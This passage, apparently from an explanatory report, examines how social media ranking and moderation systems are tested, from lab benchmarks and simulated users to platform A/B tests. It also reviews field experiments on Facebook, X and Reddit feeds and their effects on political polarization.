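Moderation labels can cause similar trouble when another team uses them for ranking. In the earlier billion-post example, a classifier with a low threshold flagged 10.9 million posts, of which only 8.7% broke the rule. That may be acceptable if a reviewer checks every flagged post before the platform acts. But if the ranking team starts using the same flag to halve a post's score, nearly ten million posts that didn't break the rule will reach fewer people without any review. The classifier and the ranking model would both still pass their own tests, because neither has become less accurate.

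The damage from a mistaken flag could also last after a reviewer removes it. Demoted posts collect fewer likes, and the ranking model may learn from this to predict fewer likes for the people who wrote them. Fewer people also see and report these posts, so reviewers have less reason to check them and notice the mistake. X already limits the reach of posts labelled as likely spam.

Testing parts together is harder than testing them separately. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and some faults appear only when three or more parts interact, as in the sleep campaign. Platforms also update their models so often that a combination that passes may soon be replaced.

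Benchmarks also usually count every post once, no matter how many people see it. A tester can't know in advance which missed violations will go viral, because that depends on the ranking system and how creators respond to it.

### What laboratory tests do well

Laboratory tests are still useful. With shared data and an agreed method, a second team can check a result without a platform's permission. The tests also need few resources and don't put users at risk. Hu's test, which swapped the answer letters in moderation prompts, took only computing time, and nobody lost a post. Some tests would be unethical on real people, such as deliberately showing relapse posts to users recovering from an eating disorder.

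Testers usually learn more from a failure in the laboratory than from a pass. If a classifier misses half of the obvious violations in a test set, engineers have good reason to expect it to do badly in use, where people will also try to evade it. Even if it catches nearly all of them, the problems with logs, feedback and combinations remain.

### Simulated users and how to check them

Simulations let testers study feedback and combinations before release. Pappalardo and colleagues note that researchers can rerun a simulation from the same starting point, changing one setting at a time. *T-RECS* (2021) describes a general simulation tool that can run Chaney and colleagues' experiment with single or repeated training. But Pappalardo and colleagues also note that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and are poor at revealing unexpected effects. For example, testers who assumed that simulated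 users always obey sleep reminders would have wrongly predicted that the Chinese campaign would succeed.

*ARTAI* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that uses simulation to audit recommenders under the DSA. An auditor could create groups of artificial users with the same interests but slightly different histories, let them interact with a recommender, and compare what each group receives. This could reveal, for example, whether a few extra views of dieting videos lead to a much more extreme feed. But the paper reports no comparison between its artificial users and real ones, so an auditor could not yet tell whether a pattern found in simulation would also occur on the platform.

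LLMs can make simulated users more flexible, because they can read a film description or a post and respond in words. *SimUSER* (2025) gave 50 LLM-driven users a recommender that offered only action and horror films. The simulated users tended to rate films in those categories higher as they scrolled, especially after more than 20 pages. This resembles the exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. The paper calls for further validation. Psychologists have written about the exposure effect for decades, so an LLM may have learned to reproduce it from its training text, which would not make the LLM any better at predicting unknown effects.

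Even a model that learns from users' choices can make a harmful system look better than it is. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study used artificial users whose true preferences were known, so the researchers could check a model that had learned from logs to imitate them. Using that model, they estimated that one long-run recommender would score 7.17 on a combined measure of engagement and respect for earlier preferences, but its true score was 3.36. The estimates still ranked that recommender well below the one with a penalty. Researchers can't observe real people's preferences directly, so they can compare only predicted and actual behaviour.

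A convincing check would have the simulator predict the results of past live experiments that its builders had not seen, including whether each change raised or lowered an outcome and by roughly how much. If it got the direction right in 16 of 20 experiments, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since coin tosses would do that well only about 0.6% of the time. The set should include experiments with surprising results, such as the sleep campaign, because a simulator built on common sense could predict the others. It should also include experiments that ran for weeks, and separate results for groups such as teenagers, since a simulator can be right about the average user but wrong about the people most at risk. Platforms hold the results of most of the experiments needed.

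## What do platforms' own live experiments leave out?

Services with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 live experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. These A/B tests try changes on real users, so they catch many problems that tests before release can't. But they measure some effects badly, including several that matter for safety.

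### How a test decides a launch

In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns users to a treatment group, which gets the changed system, or a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their behaviour then differs by more than chance would explain, the change is the likely cause. The team picks a main metric in advance, such as clicks or daily use, and sets limits on other metrics, called guardrails. If the main metric improves within a week or two and the guardrails hold, the team usually launches the change, though managers also weigh costs and benefits that the metrics leave out.

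Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OneRanker*, describe a test at Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging app Weixin. OneRanker is a generative system that finds candidate ads for Weixin's video service and narrows them down. The main metric was the value of sales from ads that aim for clicks or purchases, and the guardrails included the rates at which people clicked and bought. Tencent tested the system on growing shares of its traffic:

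| Share of traffic | Main metric | All sales from ads | Advertisers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.34% (0.16 to 2.52) | +0.41% (−0.83 to 1.65) | +0.72% (0.46 to 0.97) |
| 20% | +0.64% (0.21 to 1.08) | +0.78% (0.28 to 1.27) | +1.15% (1.00 to 1.30) |
| 80% | +0.35% (0.02 to 0.68) | +0.08% (−0.45 to 0.62) | +0.45% (0.33 to 0.57) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved each estimate. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect. The main metric rose in all three phases and the guardrails improved, so Tencent launched OneRanker for everyone. It then ran a reverse holdback, which returned 5% of traffic to the old system. The main metric was 2% higher with the new system, but the paper gives no interval for that figure. If it was as noisy as the first 5% phase, the true gain could be from about 0.8% to 3.2%.

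Sun and colleagues report their weaker results, such as the uncertain effect on total sales, but not how long the test ran. They also report nothing on scam ads, complaints or whether different groups of people saw different ads. Tencent may track these internally, but readers can't tell whether the launch changed them.

### When one group affects the other

A/B tests rely on the assumption that what happens to the treatment group doesn't affect the control group. Statisticians call such an effect interference. It is hard to avoid on a social platform because both groups see posts by the same creators.

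Suppose each user sees 100 posts a day. The current ranker includes 10 angry ones, and a new ranker, choosing from the same supply, includes 12. Creators then notice that anger gets more views and write half as many angry posts again:

| | Angry posts, control group | Angry posts, treatment group | Increase the test reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before creators adapt | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| After creators adapt | 15 | 18 | 20% |

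The test shows a 20% increase both times. But users of the new ranker went from seeing 10 angry posts to 18, an 80% increase. The comparison misses most of this because the control group's feed became angrier too. In a small test, creators may not notice the new ranker at all, so they start adapting only after the launch.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a possible case at the games platform Roblox. A new format for the pictures that advertise each game showed no clear effect in tests before launch, but a positive one afterwards. One plausible reason is that creators redesigned their pictures to suit the format. The case is more an illustration than a measurement, because the paper gives no figures and a comparison made after launch may pick up other changes.

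Zheng and Zhao argue that such tests tend to favour whichever system serves most users, usually the old one, because creators and training data have adapted to it. By the same reasoning, Tencent's reverse holdback could make OneRanker look better than it is, because nearly all the traffic was already running on OneRanker.

The two groups can also affect each other through shared training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) cites a field experiment in which the treatment group received more recently published content. The treatment group's clicks on that content also became training data for the control group's recommender. The paper calls this "symbiosis bias".

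Competition for views can even reverse an experiment's result. In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) tested a new algorithm for promoted videos on the same Weixin service by applying it to half of the creators. Those creators' videos took 56% of the views, partly at the expense of the other half. On one outcome, the usual comparison between the two halves showed a significant gain from the new algorithm, but a second experiment that kept the groups apart showed a significant loss.

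### The cost of keeping groups apart

One remedy is to randomize whole clusters, such as regions or sets of accounts that mostly follow each other. If a creator's whole audience is in one cluster, the creator faces only one ranker, and the test can detect whether the creator adapts to it. This works only when few views cross between clusters, and Zhan and colleagues judged short-video markets too interconnected for it.

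Clustering also reduces the effective sample size, because people in the same region respond to the same local news and weather. The standard correction divides the number of users by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With a million users per region and a correlation of only 0.001, each region gives about as much information as 1,000 independent people.

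A platform can also switch everyone back and forth between two systems, which is called a switchback design. But the news changes between periods, and creators have little reason to adapt to a ranker that will soon be switched off.

The most thorough remedy splits creators and viewers together, so that viewers in the treatment group see only posts by creators in the treatment group. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) uses this design because splitting viewers alone can't measure effects on creators. But it leaves each viewer with far fewer posts to choose from.

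*The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of isolating groups of viewers and creators at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Every group had the same ranking system, so any difference had to come from the isolation. In groups with 10% of viewers, cutting the available creators from 70% to 10% reduced the time people spent on new content from accounts they weren't connected to by 12.3%. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and creators, the reduction was 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but tests of creator policies usually measure new content from unconnected accounts.

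One might expect the cost to disappear on a large platform, where even 10% of creators is a lot of people. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how common exceptionally good matches between viewers and posts are. If the quality of matches follows an exponential curve, keeping a share p of n candidates lowers the quality of the best one by about:

Loss = ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577)

If a tenth of the candidates are kept, the loss is then 31% when there are 1,000 of them and 16% when there are a million. But if a few matches are far better than the rest, the loss approaches 1 − p^(1/α), where α describes how rare those matches are. This formula does not include n, the number of candidates, so adding more candidates does not shrink the loss.

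Zhan and colleagues propose a method that takes fewer resources. It models how the algorithm divides views among competing videos, then estimates what would happen if every creator had the new version. Its estimates came close to those from the isolated experiment on all three outcomes compared. However, it redistributes views among existing videos, so it would not predict what creators will make next.

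### Effects that take months

People often try a new feature because it is new and then lose interest. Pinterest found that badges raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Other effects grow over time. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that on social media, a ranking change's effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion each day, only about 28% of the effect will have appeared when a two-week test ends.

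Sometimes the direction changes as well. Sigerson and colleagues collected several examples:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook removed some penalties for clickbait and other poor content | Activity mostly higher after one month, with about 0.4% more views | Activity lower after two years |

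In each case, a company relying on the early result would have chosen the system with worse content or more interruptions, which would eventually have reduced user activity.

Most workshop participants thought such reversals were rare. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. These findings are good evidence that short tests usually predict business results, but weaker evidence about safety, because the participants named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions. Teams also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the long experiments available for comparison are not representative.

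Platforms measure slow effects mainly with long-term holdouts, groups of users who keep an older or plainer system for months or years. Facebook's clickbait result came from one. Twitter began another in 2016, which kept some users on a chronological feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. The rate of "marginally abusive" posts among the posts they saw was about 8% higher, so a chronological feed is not a harm-free baseline. The rate was probably higher because Twitter's ranked feed also filtered for quality.

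Holdouts require engineering work and withhold improvements from the people in them. Many compare the old system with dozens of later changes at once, so they can't show which change caused a difference. They don't remove interference either. Twitter's holdout group saw tweets in chronological order, but the people who wrote those tweets were mostly writing for a ranked feed. Cunningham and colleagues note that the chronological holdouts they heard about measured only effects on viewers, not on creators or users' friends.

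### Harms too rare to detect

A test can also miss a harm because it has too few people in it. A common rule for the number of users needed in each group is:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of users who normally experience the harm, and d is the change the test should detect. The factor of 16 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real change of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no change.

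Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users and a new ranker raises that by 10%. Then p is 0.0001, d is 0.00001, and each group needs about 16 million people. The number rises quickly as harms become rarer:

| Users normally affected | Users needed per group to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 160,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 160 million |

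On a platform with three billion users, a 10% rise in a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 means 30,000 more people harmed. Such a platform could put the 16 million people needed to detect this rise in each group of an experiment, but a service with 20 million users could not. Even the largest companies would struggle if they could detect the harm only through surveys, since they would have to survey 32 million users to test one ranking change.

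Detecting a 1% rise in the same harm would take even more people, 1.6 billion in each group. Twenty launches that each raised the harm by 1% would together raise it by 22%, yet each could pass its own test. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to keep a holdout group that receives none of the launches, because comparing against it could reveal the total rise with about 3.3 million people per group.

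Broad outcomes such as well-being have a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues write that ranking changes usually move these outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations within one to six months. For outcomes measured in standard deviations, the rule becomes n = 16/d², so detecting a change of 0.05 takes 6,400 survey answers per group and a change of 0.01 takes 160,000. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users held back from its newer ranking for six months and users who had it. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. A large average effect over those six months is therefore unlikely, but there could still have been a smaller one, or a serious effect on a few people.

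### Averages that hide a minority

Suppose users see an average of 10 dieting videos a week. A new ranker lowers this to 9.5 for 95% of them and raises it to 19.5 for the other 5%. The average is still 10, so a test that compares averages will show no change, even if the 5% are people with eating disorders.

At a workshop, several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people of different ages or in different countries often respond differently to a ranking change, but other participants thought large differences were rare. Their paper also describes a change at YouTube that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average across all users.

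Checking groups separately requires larger tests and raises the risk of false alarms. If a group makes up 5% of users, a test needs twenty times as many people to be as sensitive for that group as it would be for all users. A team that checks 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. It helps to choose the vulnerable groups before the test starts, but the platform must also be able to identify their members. For example, it may not know who has an eating disorder, or may have no right to ask.

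An average can also improve because people leave. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns about metrics that cover only active users. If 1,000 people make an average of 10 clicks each, and the platform then loses 200 who made only 5 each, the average among the rest rises to 11.25 while total clicks fall by 10%. Someone who quits because the feed distressed them would also be missing from the average.

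### Effects on the whole system

Some researchers have tried to measure how a ranking system affects all its users together by letting a separate ranking develop under each set of rules. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, did this with 1,534 people in the United States. Participants saw ten news articles about the same event, clicked on one, and said whether they would like or share it. Their choices changed the order in which later participants saw the articles.

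Under the neutral rules, everyone shared one ranking and only clicks counted towards an article's popularity. Under the other rules, left, centre and right each had their own ranking, and a like or share counted 100 times as much as a click. People on the left and right then clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for others. This may explain the result, because liking and sharing more gave them more influence over what everyone else saw.

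These results come from real people, but in an artificial setting where they had to click on something. Each combination of rules and topic had only three separate rankings, too few for a statistical test that treats each ranking as one observation. The experiment also changed personalization and the reward for engagement together, so the evidence that each has a separate effect comes only from the team's simulations. In those, personalization had the stronger effect on polarization.

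Other work on whole systems relies entirely on models. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then simulated a chronological feed for everyone. In every month, users spread their attention over more accounts, the audiences of different accounts overlapped more, and retweets fell modestly. Experiments that change the feeds of individual users can't measure this overlap across a whole network. But the simulated politicians and outlets posted what the real ones had posted under Twitter's ranking, so the model leaves out any change in what they would post under a chronological feed. It also assumes that nobody retweets an account they did not retweet the month before, which limits its ability to show people finding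 new sources.

In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 users who reacted to posts at random, so no post was better than another. When the feed ranked posts by popularity across the whole network, a few posts and creators got most of the views, and early reactions predicted later views almost perfectly. Real users don't react at random, but the model shows that a ranker can turn luck into large inequalities among creators. A test that counts only viewers' clicks would miss these inequalities.

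None of these studies observed creators changing what they post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that creators learn which messages ranking rewards and adjust their posts, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. If so, experiments on Facebook and Instagram could correctly find little effect on users' political attitudes over three months even if ranking increased the supply of misinformation, because the treatment and control groups would both draw on that supply.

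This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but some observations fit it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 Facebook finding that many of the most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users in the United States had administrators abroad, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia. The administrators' main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement, so they had evidently learned what the system rewarded. The finding does not show how much less of this material there would have been under a different ranker. Measuring that would require an experiment that assigned different rankers to separate groups of creators, gave them enough time to adapt, and counted what they posted as well as what viewers clicked.

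## What have experiments on real feeds found?

Platforms publish few of their own live experiments, but researchers have run several large ones that changed what people saw on Facebook, Instagram, X or Reddit and measured their attitudes. The experiments run with Meta in 2020 found almost no effect on political attitudes. Three later experiments, run without the platforms' help, found small effects.

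Most of these studies measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Participants usually rated each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 US election, Meta and a team of academics agreed to run joint experiments on consenting users. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers. Meta could not block publication, but its staff worked on the research and the data came from its systems.

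Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months and found that reshares "amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions", according to the paper's title as listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

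Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the common worry that echo chambers, where people mostly see posts from their own side, make them more extreme. Meta's software estimated each user's politics, and estimated the politics of pages and groups from the people who followed or joined them. It then lowered the ranking of everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups for a random half of 23,377 users for three months.

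Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw on Facebook and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw. The treatment group saw more from the other political side (27.9% versus 20.7%) and from sources with no clear leaning (35.9% versus 25.6%). Uncivil posts made up a slightly smaller share of its views (2.81% versus 3.15%). People in the treatment group did not spend significantly less time on Facebook, and they were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

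None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. They also estimated 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

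One likely reason is that most of the missing posts had little to do with politics. The treatment group saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but political content made up only 6.9% of the median US user's feed. If the same share of the missing posts was political, people saw only three or four fewer political posts a day. For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content and did not test increasing it, so more of it could still polarize people.

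The project's newest paper, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar result for misinformation. Reducing people's exposure to sources that repeatedly published falsehoods by about 70% had no measurable effects, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) also reports a null result, from an experiment that removed political ads from people's feeds for six weeks before the election.

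In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu urged caution about the untrustworthy-sources result. These sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, and the experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a participant viewed each day. Exposure was also very uneven, with about 53 million accounts, or 23% of the total, receiving nearly 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5%, nearly six million accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied around 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. The experiment's estimates are less precise for heavy consumers of this content, who are the people most at risk.

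A source also counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so people may now see more falsehoods than they did in 2020.

### Meta's emergency changes during the experiments

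Meta was also changing its algorithm while the experiments ran. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) pointed out that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

Most of the 63 measures remain secret. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the classifier's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post with a score of 70% lost 70% of its distribution. Others demoted news publishers that Meta rated as low quality. Meta withdrew some of the measures by early December, before the experiments ended,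 and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate the effect of the emergency changes. From 3 November, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and some of that gap probably came from those changes.

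The changes could have affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap would have been about 32% without them. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently.

According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results, and noted they had already warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results.

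The criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation. In the experiments on like-minded and untrustworthy sources, both groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency changes presumably reached both and the comparison is still fair. But those experiments compared an unusually clean feed with an even cleaner one, so their results may not apply to an ordinary month on Facebook.

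*Reply to González-Bailón et al* makes the broader objection that other researchers can't properly replicate findings that depend on a platform's own classifiers and categories. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against making it the model for future research.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did not need X's permission for the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, because in 2023 any user could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

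About 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
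| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Three times as many people had started with the algorithm on as with it off, so a lack of participants does not explain this null result.

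Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization, with estimates within 0.01 standard deviations of zero. People's views on current events did change, but party loyalties and feelings about the other side may be harder to shift in seven weeks.

To find out why opinions moved, the researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The difference was smaller for liberal posts, which made up 33.0% of the algorithmic feed and 32.0% of the chronological one. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organizations wrote 11.3% and 26.7%.

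People who switched to the algorithmic feed also began to follow more conservative activists, and turning the algorithm off did not undo this effect. Someone who follows an activist the algorithm showed them will keep seeing that activist's posts after returning to the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

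This could also explain why the chronological feed had no effect on attitudes in the Meta experiment. That experiment only switched the algorithm off, and many participants had used it for years. If the algorithm had already influenced which pages and groups they followed, three months without it might have changed little. The Meta result therefore doesn't rule out that ranking had affected people's opinions earlier. But Facebook's ranking may not have favoured one political side, so the X result doesn't show that it affected opinions on Facebook.

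The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on comes from 1,206 people, about 600 in each group. By the earlier sample-size rule of thumb, an experiment with groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 standard deviations or more, although adjusting for people's earlier answers lowers that threshold somewhat. Small studies that find a significant effect often overestimate its size, so the true effect may be smaller than the estimated 0.12.

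People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently from those who had kept the default. Those who had chosen it were slightly older and more likely to have a college degree. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers couldn't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger desire for control.

The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views barely changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in that setting. The direction of the shift could therefore differ in another country. X has also replaced the ranking system since 2023.

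### Facebook's ranking before 2020

No experiment has kept people on different assigned feeds for many years, but other data can show how ranking changes coincided with changes in content. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) used lists, shared by 1,115 American users, of the public pages and groups they followed. They then collected 193 million posts that a sample of those pages and groups had published between 2012 and 2023.

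In 2018 Facebook introduced "Meaningful Social Interactions", an update that ranked posts from public pages lower. Zaman and colleagues found that the political share of content then rose sharply because non-political posts lost visibility. People in the 2020 experiments had therefore spent two years with a ranking that may have made their feeds more political.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because there was no control group and other events in 2018 could have contributed. The data also cover posts from the pages and groups that users followed, not what appeared in each user's feed, and the two can differ greatly. Political posts made up 18% of this dataset, while political content made up 6.9% of what the median user saw in 2020. But the two studies used different classifiers and covered different periods.

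### Reordering a feed in the browser

Researchers can also use a browser extension to test rankings that no platform offers. Participants install the extension on their computers, and it intercepts the posts in their feed before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server. Models there score each post, the server changes the order, and the extension displays the new feed. The control group's posts pass through the same extension with a similar delay, so a slower feed can't explain a difference between the groups.

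The platform still chooses which posts arrive. An extension can reorder or hide them and add posts the researchers have collected elsewhere, but it can't search all the posts on the platform.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in the summer of 2024, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). An LLM checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. The software flagged posts with at least four of them. Before the researchers changed the feeds, flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

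In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts taken from other participants' feeds. Both lasted ten days, with the changes active for the last seven.

| Difference from the control group | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 points (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 points (−4.8 to −0.2) |
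| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

Participants rated warmth, anger and sadness on scales from 0 to 100. The confidence intervals for warmth almost reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny or nearly twice as large as the estimates. But warmth changed in opposite directions in the two experiments, as the researchers had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

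The effects on emotions appeared in short surveys inside the feed, but not in the survey after the experiment. The changes had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. An A/B test that tracked only those measures would not have detected the difference in how people felt about the other party.

### Five rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit in a six-month experiment around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

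| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
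| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an LLM expected people in both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources, matched to each user's interests | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points, because they felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The estimated effect was a reduction for every ranker, but the estimates were too imprecise to show which ranker worked best.

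The effects on use differed by platform. Time on X rose by about 19 seconds a day, while it fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit. Changing a ranking to reduce polarization therefore doesn't always reduce activity on a platform. However, the extension measured only desktop use, so some people may have moved to or from their phones.

People also reported worse experiences. An index covering meaningful connections, useful information and upsetting content fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, possibly because news can be unpleasant and both rankers showed people posts from accounts they did not follow. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization and the largest fall in reported experience. The ranker that moved toxic posts down reduced polarization without a significant fall in reported experience.

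Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three: polarization, experience and time spent. They found no significant effects on news knowledge, mental health, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. If the rankers had no effects and the ten tests were independent, three or more would be significant by chance about 1% of the time.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the main analysis, and 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out of each group at similar rates, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But the results come from people willing to keep a research extension installed, who may be more patient with an altered feed than other users.

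The participants were also unusual because the researchers recruited only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop. The extension could not change what these people saw on their phones, which probably made the measured effects smaller. But people who mostly use phones might respond differently, so researchers can't estimate the effect on them by simply scaling up the result.

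### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform | Change to the feed | Length | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | One third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Fewer or more hostile political posts | 7 days | Other party rated 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder |
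| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit | Five alternative rankers | 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller |

The most plausible explanation is that the experiments changed different kinds of content. Nyhan and colleagues changed who the posts came from, but the share of uncivil posts barely moved. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all hostile political posts from view. One of the two rankers with significant effects in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also moved hostile posts down. Add News fits this explanation less well because it worked by adding news.

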